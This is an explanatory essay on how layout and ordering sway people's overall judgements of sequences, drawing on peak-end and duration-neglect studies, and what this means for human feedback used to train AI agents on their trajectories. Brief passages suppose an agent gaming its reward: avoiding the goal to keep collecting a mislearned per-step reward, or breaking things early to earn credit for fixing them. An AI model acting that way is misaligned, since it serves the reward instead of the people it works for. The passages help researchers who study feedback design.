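# How presentation changes people's judgements of long sequences of outcomes, and what this means for feedback on agent trajectories

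## What it means to judge a long sequence of outcomes

A dental operation, a holiday and a long job by a software agent are each a series of moments, some better than others. To judge the whole, a person must turn the series into a single answer. Psychologists have studied this step closely since the early 1990s, at first with pain and unpleasant films. They found that the answer depends on the moments themselves but can also change with how they are listed, ordered, divided up or asked about.

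The same problem now arises in training AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task over many steps by itself. Developers train and grade agents partly on the judgements of people who look at an on-screen record of what the agents did. If the layout of the record affects those judgements, it can also affect the agent's later behaviour.

A moment rating measures how good or bad one step of a sequence is by itself. A retrospective evaluation is one overall verdict on a sequence, given after it ends. Temporal integration means valuing a sequence by adding up its moment ratings over time. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use the economists' terms instant utility, remembered utility and total utility for roughly these three things. A presentation effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone shows a sequence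 or asks about it, when the sequence itself is unchanged.

### Two sessions with a drill

Suppose a volunteer sits through a loud drilling noise and rates her discomfort every five minutes, from 0 (none) to 10 (almost unbearable). She rates her first session {2, 5, 8} and her second {2, 5, 8, 4}. The second session repeats the first and adds five unpleasant minutes at the end. Which session was worse?

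The judgement depends on how one combines the ratings. One can add them, average them, or average only the worst and the last, which are 8 and 4 for the longer session.

| Rule | {2, 5, 8} | {2, 5, 8, 4} | Worse session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 15 | 19 | the longer |
| Averaging | 5 | 4.75 | the shorter |
| Averaging peak and end | 8 | 6 | the shorter |

Only adding makes the longer session worse. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) illustrates the case for adding with an example from earlier work, a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections differ from seven only by the pain of the eighth and ninth, then suffering adds up, and extra pain at the end of an episode can only make the episode worse. Psychologists call this rule temporal monotonicity.

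Kahneman and colleagues gave the argument a formal footing. They set three conditions on the total value of an experience. Joining on a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, leaves the total alone. Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total. Swapping one part for a better part improves the whole. They proved that anyone who accepts all of this must value a sequence by an integral over time:

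V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the moment rating at time t, and v is a function that never falls as the rating rises and equals zero at the neutral point. If the ratings are equally spaced in time and v is the rating itself, the integral becomes the sum in the table. The order of the moments does not affect the total.

The condition about swapping parts is most open to doubt, because the worth of a part can depend on its neighbours. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that whether a hard walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. They include this dependence in the moment rating, so that the person rates the walk as it feels after the tennis. That works for feelings, which a person can report at the time, but it is harder for work, where the worth of a step may only become clear much later.

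Varey and Kahneman (1992) gave participants series of discomfort ratings that other people had supposedly made during an unpleasant experience, and asked them to evaluate each episode overall. The main set covered every combination of three lengths (15, 25 and 35 minutes), four ranges of intensity, and a rising or falling trend. The two drill sessions above come from this study, and people rated the longer one more favourably. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) write that participants judged the longer session "much less aversive".

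Length also had little effect on the evaluations across the rest of the episodes. Fredrickson and Kahneman reported a reanalysis of the data in which the peak and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variance in the evaluations, and duration added another 3%. This line of work produced the terms "peak-end rule", for the finding that overall verdicts track the most intense moment and the last one, and "duration neglect", for the finding that length has little effect on the verdict. Neither finding holds everywhere. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) applied heat to people's forearms and found that duration made little difference when the heat was steady but mattered when it rose or fell.

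The preference for {2, 5, 8, 4} does not by itself show that people used peak and end, since plain averaging also favours the longer session. The size of the gap does not settle the question either, even though averaging separates the sessions by only a quarter of a point. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, repeated the task and got group means that closely matched the original ones (a correlation of .89). Those means correlated almost equally with averaging (.87) and with peak-end (.84), so they could not show which rule best described individuals. Individually, 59% of the 37 students who read number lists were best described by averaging all the ratings, 19% by the peak-end rule and 5% by adding. The original result is therefore good evidence that people did not add, but weaker evidence about what they did instead.

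Bad memory doesn't explain this result either, because the participants had every number in front of them, much as a person who grades an agent has the log. Two changes in presentation also altered people's judgements without changing the numbers. When Liersch and McKenzie drew the ratings as bar charts on a fixed time axis, length began to affect people's judgements. *Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and colleagues, mentions unpublished experiments in which people who chose directly between a short and a long profile almost always took the one with less pain, although most people who judge such profiles one at a time implicitly favour the longer one.

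### From a pair of trajectories to a trained agent

A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of what an agent saw, did and produced during a run. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyses coding-agent trajectories in which each step consists of the model's written thought, an action such as a shell command, and the observation that came back. In one example, an agent worked on a fault in astropy, a software library for astronomers. It wrote a script that reproduced the fault, searched the code for the cause, patched it, ran the script again as a check, tidied up and submitted. Even in a run this short, the steps depend on one another. The same test command helps the agent find the fault when run before an edit and checks the repair when run afterwards.

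Trajectory feedback means human ratings or comparisons of such records, or of parts of them, for use in training or evaluation. It is needed in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that marks how good each action was. For many real tasks, nobody can write a rule that produces the right number. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, which is to estimate the reward from human feedback, most often from comparisons between two outputs, and train the agent on the estimate.

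In the simplest version, the agent attempts a task twice, producing trajectories A and B. A rater looks at both and picks the better one. The label records only this choice, not how much better the rater thought it was or why.

From many such labels the developer fits a reward model, a model that scores new behaviour. Suppose it gives each step a score r, and that the score R of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. (Some developers have the model score the whole trajectory in one go, and the next part works the same way.) The developer then needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links a rater's underlying values to the picks the rater makes. The standard choice is the logistic formula, also known as the Bradley-Terry model after two statisticians:

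P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance, and with a four-point lead, 98%. To fit the model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the sum of −log P over all the labels, where P is the probability the formula gives to the trajectory that the rater picked.

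If each moment's reward is minus its discomfort, the short drill session scores −15 and the long one −19. On the logistic formula, a rater who adds up the rewards would pick the short session about 98% of the time. But suppose 70 raters in 100 pick the long one (the figure is invented). The sessions share their first three moments, so those scores cancel, and the difference between R(long) and R(short) is the score of the fourth moment. To reproduce the 70% share, the fit has to give that moment, which is five minutes of discomfort at level 4, a positive reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

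Most raters who saw two short lists side by side would probably notice the extra pain, and the problem would not arise. Two runs of an agent seldom line up like this. They may differ from the first step, in which case a rater can't simply set aside the steps they share. And while five more minutes of drilling makes the experience worse, an extra step in an agent's work may be the check that catches an error.

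Once the developer has a reward model, the agent produces new trajectories, the model scores them, and each training update makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Metz and colleagues state the goal as the highest expected discounted reward, where discounting means that later rewards count for less. The longer drill session would still score worse under discounting, which shrinks its extra penalty but doesn't remove it. People never read most of the new trajectories, so a habit the reward model learned from the raters can affect far more trajectories than the raters saw.

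In their formal account of feedback, Metz and colleagues treat each piece as conditional on a "feedback state", which covers the condition of the human (knowledge, exhaustion), the interface (the information and controls on offer) and the agent. The logistic formula above has no term for this state. It treats a pick as evidence only about A and B, so if the interface affected the pick, that effect ends up in the fitted scores.

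### How long the runs are

Presentation matters more because raters can't read everything. Jyu and colleagues measured 3,973 raw logs from coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. The logs averaged 35,664 lines and just over three million characters. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, an average log would take about 34 hours to read. Logs from SWE-agent, one of the agent programs, running Claude Sonnet 4 averaged more than ten million characters.

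Those runs come from models released by the middle of 2025, and each run deals with a single fault. Models have improved since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, evaluates AI models and tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

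A time horizon does not give the length of an agent's run, though. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. The human times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's estimates with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nobody can therefore convert a horizon into pages of log. But even the older logs, which take some 34 hours each to read, are far too long for anyone to read in full to produce a single label.

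So the rater judges a trace, the version of a trajectory that an interface shows. Jyu and colleagues built a viewer that reduces the average log to a graph of about 35 nodes and shows the full text of a step only when the user clicks. Anyone who reduces a log in this way has to decide what people see first and what they see only if they look for it.

### What a feedback collector has to decide

Whoever sets up trajectory feedback makes most of these decisions, knowingly or not, before rating begins.

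- The target comes first: whether the verdict should cover the finished product, the agent's conduct along the way, or the total of good and harm done.
- Raters can judge at different times, step by step as the run unfolds or once at the end.
- There is the matter of horizon, meaning how far beyond the end of the run a rater should look. A patch that passes its tests today may cause trouble in a month.
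- The collector can show whole trajectories or segments, which are stretches cut out of a trajectory for separate judgement, and has to put them in some order.
- The display may be a raw log, a list of scores, a chart or a purpose-built viewer.
- A summary may stand in for the record. Often the nearest one to hand is the agent's self-report, its own closing account of what it did.
- Last is the question, which includes both its wording and the response mode, the form of answer it calls for: a choice, a rating, a price or an allocation.

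## Deciding what the judgement should measure

If raters prefer one run on the original screen and the other on a redesigned screen, one of those judgements is wrong unless the runs are equally good. Which one is wrong depends on what the collector wanted raters to judge. A presentation effect is an error only relative to that target, so the collector has to choose the target before choosing a display or a question.

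Imagine an agent whose job is to repair a fault in a booking system. It spends an hour on a wrong theory, breaks two other features, restores them, and at last tries a change it has no good reason to believe in. The change works. A rater who calls this run good or bad could mean at least five things:

- The sum of moments counts the good and harm of every step. Most of these steps did harm or wasted time, so the run does badly.
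- The final result is all that matters to someone who just wants bookings to work, and here the run succeeds.
- The quality of the decisions depends on what the agent knew when it made them. The last guess was a poor decision that turned out well.
- The rater's later satisfaction is how pleased the rater will be in, say, a month, when the repair has held or failed.
- The shape of the whole is the way the parts fit together. A rater might give credit for the recovery, or object that the hour of work contributed nothing to the repair.

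Later satisfaction is an unusual target because the display can change it. A customer who only ever reads a cheerful summary may stay satisfied with bad work.

Coding agents pass tests despite poor decisions often enough that *AgentLens* (2026), which calls this the "Lucky Pass" problem, proposes a separate score for how an agent worked. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines four signals. Two measure whether the agent visited the right parts of the solution space, and two measure whether it moved through them in a plausible order, with penalties for backtracking and blind retries. The booking agent would lose points on this score even though it would pass its tests.

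Most of the argument about whether people judge sequences badly, though, concerns the sum of moments and the shape of the whole.

### The case for adding

Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already decided, by a separate value judgement, that the quality of experience is what counts. Given that decision, they regard preferring the longer of two painful episodes as a mistake, and a short proof supports this view.

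Under their first condition, adding five neutral minutes to the shorter drill session, {2, 5, 8}, doesn't change its total. Under their second, replacing those neutral minutes with discomfort at level 4 can't improve the total. That replacement produces the longer session, {2, 5, 8, 4}, so the longer session can't be better than the shorter one. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that adding neutral time changes the total, or that making a moment worse can make the whole session better.

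The condition about swapping parts, which economists call separability, is the most open to doubt. It means that if f is at least as good as g, then f followed by h is at least as good as g followed by h, and the same holds when h comes first. The proof does not need this condition, but the stronger conclusion that order makes no difference does. A person can therefore accept that the drill preference is a mistake and still think that an improving sequence is better than the same sequence reversed.

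A plain sum requires one more condition. If the ratings in two sequences rise by the same amount for the same length of time, the better sequence must stay better. This makes differences between ratings meaningful, and the total becomes V = ∫ u(t) dt, with no transformation of the ratings. Anyone who adds up step scores from an agent's log also relies on this condition, so a rise from 2 to 3 has to be worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9.

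Kahneman and colleagues also argue that people's choices between experiences can go against their own wishes. In one of their experiments, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Yet everyone pulled their hand out as soon as the rules allowed, and nobody showed any sign in interviews of wanting extra pain.

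Choices can be poor evidence of what is good for the chooser. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he uses both toasters equally readily, even though one hurts him. They ask, "Do preferences that exhibit almost total duration neglect deserve respect?" They don't conclude that others should overrule such preferences, because freedom has value and people abuse the power to coerce. These reasons to defer to people's preferences are weaker for trajectory feedback, where the rater is grading an agent's work, not making choices about their own life.

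### The case for shape

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of how well the person fares at each moment. He describes two lives, one that rises from deprivation and setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that slides from a blissful childhood and early triumphs into misery. He stipulates that their good and bad moments match exactly, so the sums are equal. He thinks most people would still call the rising life better.

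A defender of adding could reply that people don't really accept the stipulation, perhaps because they assume that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood. Velleman doubts this. He thinks people would more likely explain their preference by saying that a life that gets better is, other things being equal, better than one that gets worse. He also argues that if value simply added up, a happy childhood would guarantee a minimum value for the whole life. But nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

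Velleman thinks the value of a success depends on how it fits into the rest of a life, not simply on how late it comes. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, with no other details, might well be indifferent. He starts to care when he learns that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come before a fall. The connections between events matter as well as the trend. Years of struggle become a good investment if they end in an election victory, but the same struggle is pointless if it ends with a lottery win and early retirement, even though the politician may be equally well off from day to day.

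Velleman compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, followed by a happy second marriage. In the other, the couple work through ten unhappy years and their marriage becomes happy. The moments can be equally good and bad in both lives, but in the second the bad years led to the later happiness. If he is right that this connection matters, no formula can calculate a life's value from ratings of its moments, even in the correct order, because the ratings omit the connection.

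The best reply from those who favour adding up momentary ratings is to include the connections between moments in the ratings, as Kahneman and colleagues did with the walk after tennis. *A new well-being atomism* takes a similar approach. It holds that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, but its account of momentary value is meant to capture the relations between them. Velleman would object to letting later events change the value of earlier moments, since a deprived youth does not become pleasant because the person's hopes came true at fifty. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with two of the axioms behind adding, separability and the neutral treatment of time.

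Revising earlier scores in light of later events is less strange for agents, because a step's usefulness doesn't depend on what anyone felt at the time. A rater can decide at step 90 that step 12 was the useful one. But if raters may revise every step score once they know the ending, the scores can add up to almost any overall verdict, so requiring the sum to match the verdict rules out very little. Nobody can collect final step scores until the run ends, either.

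Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that lives are better when they slope upwards, but asks why. The explanation matters for agents because, if improvement were good in itself, an agent could earn credit by breaking things early and mending them later. Velleman's view is less open to this problem because he values how later events change the significance of earlier ones, not the slope itself. Raters would still need to distinguish an honest recovery from the repair of damage the agent caused itself. People tend to prefer sequences that improve, but that tendency alone doesn't show that the preference is justified.

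The two views call for different procedures. Someone who wants the sum can collect step scores and add them by machine, without asking for an overall verdict. A list of scores isn't enough for judging the shape, because raters have to see which step led to which.

### A longer procedure with a milder end

A medical procedure can be worse by the sum of its moments but better by later satisfaction. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) discusses a randomised trial in which doctors prolonged some colonoscopies by leaving the instrument still for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant, and more of them returned for a repeat examination, even though the extra time added to their total discomfort.

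Armitage finds two points in favour of the practice. It benefits patients, because repeat examinations catch disease early, and it appears fair, because a few extra minutes use few resources and the groups who now attend least would gain most. But it raises a problem of consent, because patients would probably regard extra pain with no immediate medical purpose as a significant decision, and a doctor who keeps quiet takes that decision away from them. Silence isn't a harmless nudge either, since patients can't refuse something they don't know about. Telling them might destroy the effect, but nobody has tested this.

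Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that a doctor foresees but does not intend. He argues that it doesn't justify the extra pain, because the doctor intends that pain as a means and because there are other ways to get patients to return. The first reason is debatable, because the memory improves due to the mildness of the last minutes. A painless ending would presumably work at least as well, so the remaining discomfort looks more like a side effect. The second reason is enough to defeat the defence on its own.

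The case gives little support to the idea that shape matters in itself. The added minutes don't redeem the earlier pain or give it a purpose. The improved memory is valuable for its effects, and someone who judges an experience by adding up its moments could approve of the practice if the later gains in health outweighed the extra discomfort. A pleasant final message from an agent may improve a rater's verdict in the same way, but without any medical benefit to offset the drawbacks.

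### Three formulas for trajectories

A developer who fits a reward model chooses what the judgement should measure by choosing a preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues compare three preference models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each model reduces a segment to one number and puts the difference between two segments' numbers into the logistic formula.

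Two quantities are needed to define them. V\*(s) is the total reward that an ideal agent could expect to collect from situation s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then behaves ideally. With r for the reward at each step:

partial return = Σ r

change in expected return = Σ r + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Partial return is the sum of the rewards at each moment in the segment. Change in expected return also counts how much the agent's situation improved or worsened. Regret measures how much worse each decision was than the best one available, regardless of what happened next. Lower regret is better, so regret enters the logistic formula with a minus sign.

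An invented grid world, similar to those used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, shows how they differ. A delivery van stands five moves from its goal, and a coin lies one cell behind it. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, collecting the coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the run. A tunnel beside the van leads to the cell next to the goal half the time and to a sheep the other half. Reaching the sheep subtracts 50 and ends the run. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, for a score of 50 − 5 = 45.

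Segments A, B and C each have two moves. In A, the van fetches the coin and returns to its starting cell. In B, it drives two cells towards the goal. In C, it enters the tunnel, comes out next to the goal by luck, and drives into it.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetch the coin | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B: drive towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: lucky tunnel | 48 | 3 | 46.5 |

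The three rankings all differ. By partial return the order is C, A, B. By change in expected return it is C, B, A, because B leaves the van two moves closer to the goal and A leaves it where it was. By regret it is B, A, C. C comes last because entering the tunnel is worth −1 + ½(49) + ½(−50) = −1.5 on average, which is 46.5 less than driving straight, and its regret would be the same if the van had met the sheep. The logistic formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked over B under partial return and a 27% chance under either of the other measures.

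Regret differs from change in expected return because of the tunnel. When each action has only one possible result, each measure is the negative of the other, as A and B show. In that case, regret and partial return also rank two complete runs from the same start the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore assumes comparisons of whole trajectories, to limit the damage from a wrong preference model. Comparing whole trajectories works for short runs in a simulator but is harder for agents whose logs take days to read.

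### Which formula fits people's choices

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested partial return against regret on real choices. Nearly all work on learning from comparisons at the time assumed partial return, which Knox and colleagues criticised for ignoring where a segment leads. Partial return gives no penalty to a car speeding towards a wall if the clip stops before the crash, but it does penalise a car that escapes with a scrape.

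The researchers recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards described as dollars. Participants drove the van in practice rounds, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find. This put the regret model at some disadvantage, because it assumes people can recognise good decisions.

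Regret still predicted the choices better. The researchers compared the models by their average −log P, the quantity that developers minimise when they fit a reward model. Coin-flipping scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Partial return gave the actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%, so regret's advantage is real but small, and neither model predicted individual choices well. Stronger evidence is that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still favoured the segment that left the van better placed.

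The difference also affected the resulting driving. With large sets of preferences, reward functions learned under either model led to near-optimal driving, but with small sets, those learned under the regret model did so more often. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons only to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch, the model led to driving that was worse than random.

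Knox and colleagues also proved that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the right reward under partial return. For example, imagine a choice between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. A rater who always picks the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble beats the safe action on average only if the win is worth 11. Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward if all the segments have the same number of steps. A developer could then learn a reward of +1 per step when the true reward was −1, and the agent would avoid the goal to keep collecting reward.

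The experiment is now four years old. Participants knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map, and no move had a random result, so the data can't show whether they were judging decisions or prospects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Hejna and others (2023) later used regret to train agents directly from comparisons, and that Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a measure related to change in expected return that doesn't assume ideal play after the segment ends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran experiments that tried to steer raters towards one preference model or another, and the judgements of raters who weren't steered already fitted regret fairly well.

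Most language model training has treated a whole response as one step, which largely removes the differences between models of human judgement. Those differences return when an agent acts over many steps.

### Comparing progress as well as success

The final result is often easy to check, but comparing runs by it alone leaves many pairs tied. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) used logs from five families of tests that covered text games, office work and software repair, and found that 74.9% of pairs tied when the comparison used only success or failure. The study involved no human raters.

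Diaz's alternative compares how early each run reached each level of progress. Let g(R) be the first step at which a run has achieved a share R of the task, or infinity if it never does. One version, return-paired preference, goes through the levels R₁, R₂ and so on that either run reached:

Δ = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × sign[g′(Rₖ) − g(Rₖ)]

One version of the measure compares when two runs reach each level of completion. The run that reaches a level first wins a share equal to the progress made since the previous level, and the measure favours the run with the larger total. Suppose run A completes 60% of a task by step 4 and all of it by step 20, while run B reaches the same points at steps 10 and 15. A wins the first 60% and B wins the remaining 40%, so A leads by 20 percentage points. A second version compares completion first and uses time only to break ties. Both runs complete the task, so it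 favours B, which finished sooner. A third version compares how long each run took to get from one level to the next.

| What the comparison uses | Tied pairs of runs | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Success, discounted for length | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| Furthest progress reached | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| Timing of progress (three versions) | 34–35% | 74–78% |

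Fewer ties are weak evidence on their own, because breaking ties by coin toss would also remove them all. The last column is better evidence because it counts only statistically significant differences between models. When Diaz compared runs of the same model with each other, none of the measures showed a false difference. Measuring success alone was weakest on tests that nearly all models passed or nearly all failed.

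Diaz also built simulated agents with a known order of quality by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an ideal agent. The timing measures put at least 94% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 12.8% for success alone. This result deserves less weight because noise makes an agent slower to reach its goal, so a measure based on speed was bound to do well.

Diaz acknowledges that, outside the simulator, the method depends on the intermediate goals marking real progress and on sooner being better. Both assumptions can fail in agents' work. An agent that tests its repair before moving on reaches the next intermediate goal later than one that skips the test, and so loses the comparison. A collector who values such checks has to make them intermediate goals too, or judge the decisions directly.

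## Judging a finished sequence: peaks, endings and neglected length

Whatever a collector wants to measure, the cheapest way to label a run is to have someone watch it and then ask them how good it was. The rater has to recall what they can of the run and turn it into one answer, and information can be lost at either step. Pain and films suited the early research because people could report how they felt from moment to moment, and researchers could compare those reports with people's later overall judgements.

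### From snapshots to a verdict

Fredrickson and Kahneman contrast two pictures of how people remember an episode. If memory worked like a film, a person could run it again, and each part would count for as long as it lasted. If it worked like a handful of photographs, the person would have a few striking moments to go on and no direct record of the time between them. Fredrickson and Kahneman favour the photographs. They propose that people reach a verdict by taking a weighted average of moments, most of which get no weight at all:

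V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here u₁ to uₙ are the moment ratings and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Plain averaging gives every moment the weight 1/n. The peak-end rule gives ½ to the most intense moment, ½ to the last, and nothing to the others. Because the weights sum to 1, giving weight to an extra minute leaves less for the rest, which is how a milder last stretch could improve people's judgement of the longer drill session.

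Under the peak-end rule, steady discomfort at level 5 gets a verdict of 5 whether it lasts ten minutes or thirty. Any kind of averaging would give the same result, so duration neglect alone is no evidence for the peak-end rule. Length can still affect the verdict indirectly. If pain builds up, a longer episode will reach a higher peak and a worse end, and people will judge it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman claim only that length has little effect beyond its effect on the moment ratings.

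People may rely on peaks and endings because those moments are easy to remember. In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences* (2015), Poirier, Kusev and colleagues found that people's ratings of word lists depended on where a negative item appeared and how easily they could recall it. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, describe earlier work in which a delay after a sequence made people remember the first items better and the last ones worse. After the delay, people also gave more weight to the beginning when judging the sequence.

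Another explanation is that people may know how long something lasted but not pay attention to its length when they judge it. The early experiments offer some support for both explanations.

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students film clips with no plot. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some were horrible, such as an amputation. Each of the twelve test clips had a short version of 21 to 41 seconds and a long one of 64 to 125 seconds. Every student saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one. While watching, the students turned a knob to show how they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

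Making the unpleasant clips about three times as long raised average discomfort from 55 to 65. For the pleasant clips, length made no reliable difference. Two of these, a puppy with a flower and waves on a beach, even got lower ratings in their long versions. If the students had judged the clips by adding up their feelings over time, the long versions should have scored higher, because average feelings stayed positive throughout the waves and almost to the end of the puppy clip.

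Once Fredrickson and Kahneman held the peak and end of the live ratings constant, the correlation between length and verdict was close to zero (.06 for the pleasant clips and −.02 for the unpleasant ones). They treat these figures with caution, partly because a longer clip has more chances to reach a higher peak. Some of the influence of length may therefore be counted as influence of the peak.

In the cold-water experiment described earlier, both trials began with 60 seconds at 14 °C, and the longer trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed to 15 °C. On a scale from 0 to 14, participants' discomfort was about 8.4 after the first minute of either trial. It fell by 2.65 points on average during the extra 30 seconds, though the water was still painful.

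The preference for the longer trial appeared mainly among people who felt the improvement. Kahneman and colleagues report that 17 of the 21 people whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose to repeat the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose the longer trial and 6 the shorter. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the difference is what one would expect if the last moments drove the choice.

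Participants also tended to say that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst, although its first minute was identical to the whole of the shorter trial. Their choices correlated .80 with their comparison of overall discomfort, but only .16 with their comparison of the trials' lengths. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people knew about the length and did not use it. That conclusion fits the 17 of 32 participants who correctly said the longer trial had lasted longer better than it fits the 9 who saw no difference or the 6 who thought it was shorter.

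*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports the hospital trial that Armitage discusses. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to the ordinary procedure or to the extended one, in which the instrument stayed in place for up to three minutes at the end. Staff opened the envelope with the instruction only when the procedure reached its final stage, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. Patients rated their pain every minute and judged the procedure overall once the sedatives had worn off.

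The extended procedure ended with less pain, 1.7 out of 10 instead of 2.5. Patients who underwent it rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. The effect is real but small, about a fifth of the ordinary spread between patients.

The evidence that the milder ending made people more likely to return is weaker than Armitage's account of the trial suggests. Over roughly five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings.

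| Correlation with the overall verdict | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | .77 | .76 | .44 |
| End | .70 | .66 | .33 |
| Average of all moments | not reported | not reported | .56 |
| Duration | .13 | .25 | .10 |

The figures for the clips compare different clips seen by the same person, while those for colonoscopy compare different patients, so it makes sense to compare figures within each column rather than across columns. Duration is the weakest predictor in all three columns. But among the colonoscopy patients, the best single predictor of the overall judgement was the plain average.

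### Why the average is hard to rule out

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peaks and ends correlated .581 with people's overall judgements of an experience (95% confidence interval .487 to .661), accounting for about a third of the variance. They predicted these judgements better than the experience's first part, least intense part, trend or variability did. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of the experience predicted judgements about as well as peaks and ends did.

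That tie is hard to interpret because the three measures are correlated. Someone with a painful colonoscopy will usually have a high average, a high peak and a fairly painful end. As an invented example, suppose that raters use only the average, and that their verdicts correlate .65 with it because of noise. If a score built from the peak and the end correlates .9 with the average, it will also correlate about .9 × .65 = .59 with the verdicts, even though no rater used it. Similarly, the average can correlate strongly with verdicts that depend only on peaks and ends.

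Adding a mild ending doesn't show which of the two rules people follow either, since it usually lowers the average as well as the end. In the colonoscopy trial, the mean of peak and end pain was about 0.45 points lower in the extended group, and average pain was 0.2 points lower. Patients' overall ratings differed by 0.5, which looks closer to what the peak-end rule predicts. But the margin of error around 0.5 includes both figures, and the overall ratings used a different scale from the live ones.

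A better test is whether peaks and ends improve a prediction that already includes the average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants reported how happy they were several times a day, for a total of 131,575 reports. Afterwards, everyone rated how happy they were in general, and some also answered one of two questions about those four weeks.

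Each person's average report explained 45.7% of the variance in how far people agreed with "In general, I feel happy". Adding their happiest and last moments raised this to 48.1%. The same addition raised the figure only from 34.2% to 34.9% when the question was about the past four weeks, and from 54.9% to 55.1% when people had to estimate their own average report. For that estimate, neither the peak nor the end made a significant difference. Far fewer people answered the last two questions, about 400 each, so small effects were easier to miss. Still, the clearest effects came from the general question, which was not about those four weeks and is therefore a weaker test of how people sum up a particular episode.

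Peaks and ends carried more weight when the researchers used a person's happiest and last weeks instead of single moments. But the happiest week correlated .89 with the four-week average and the last week .87, compared with .57 and .63 for the corresponding single moments, so the weekly measures largely reflected the average.

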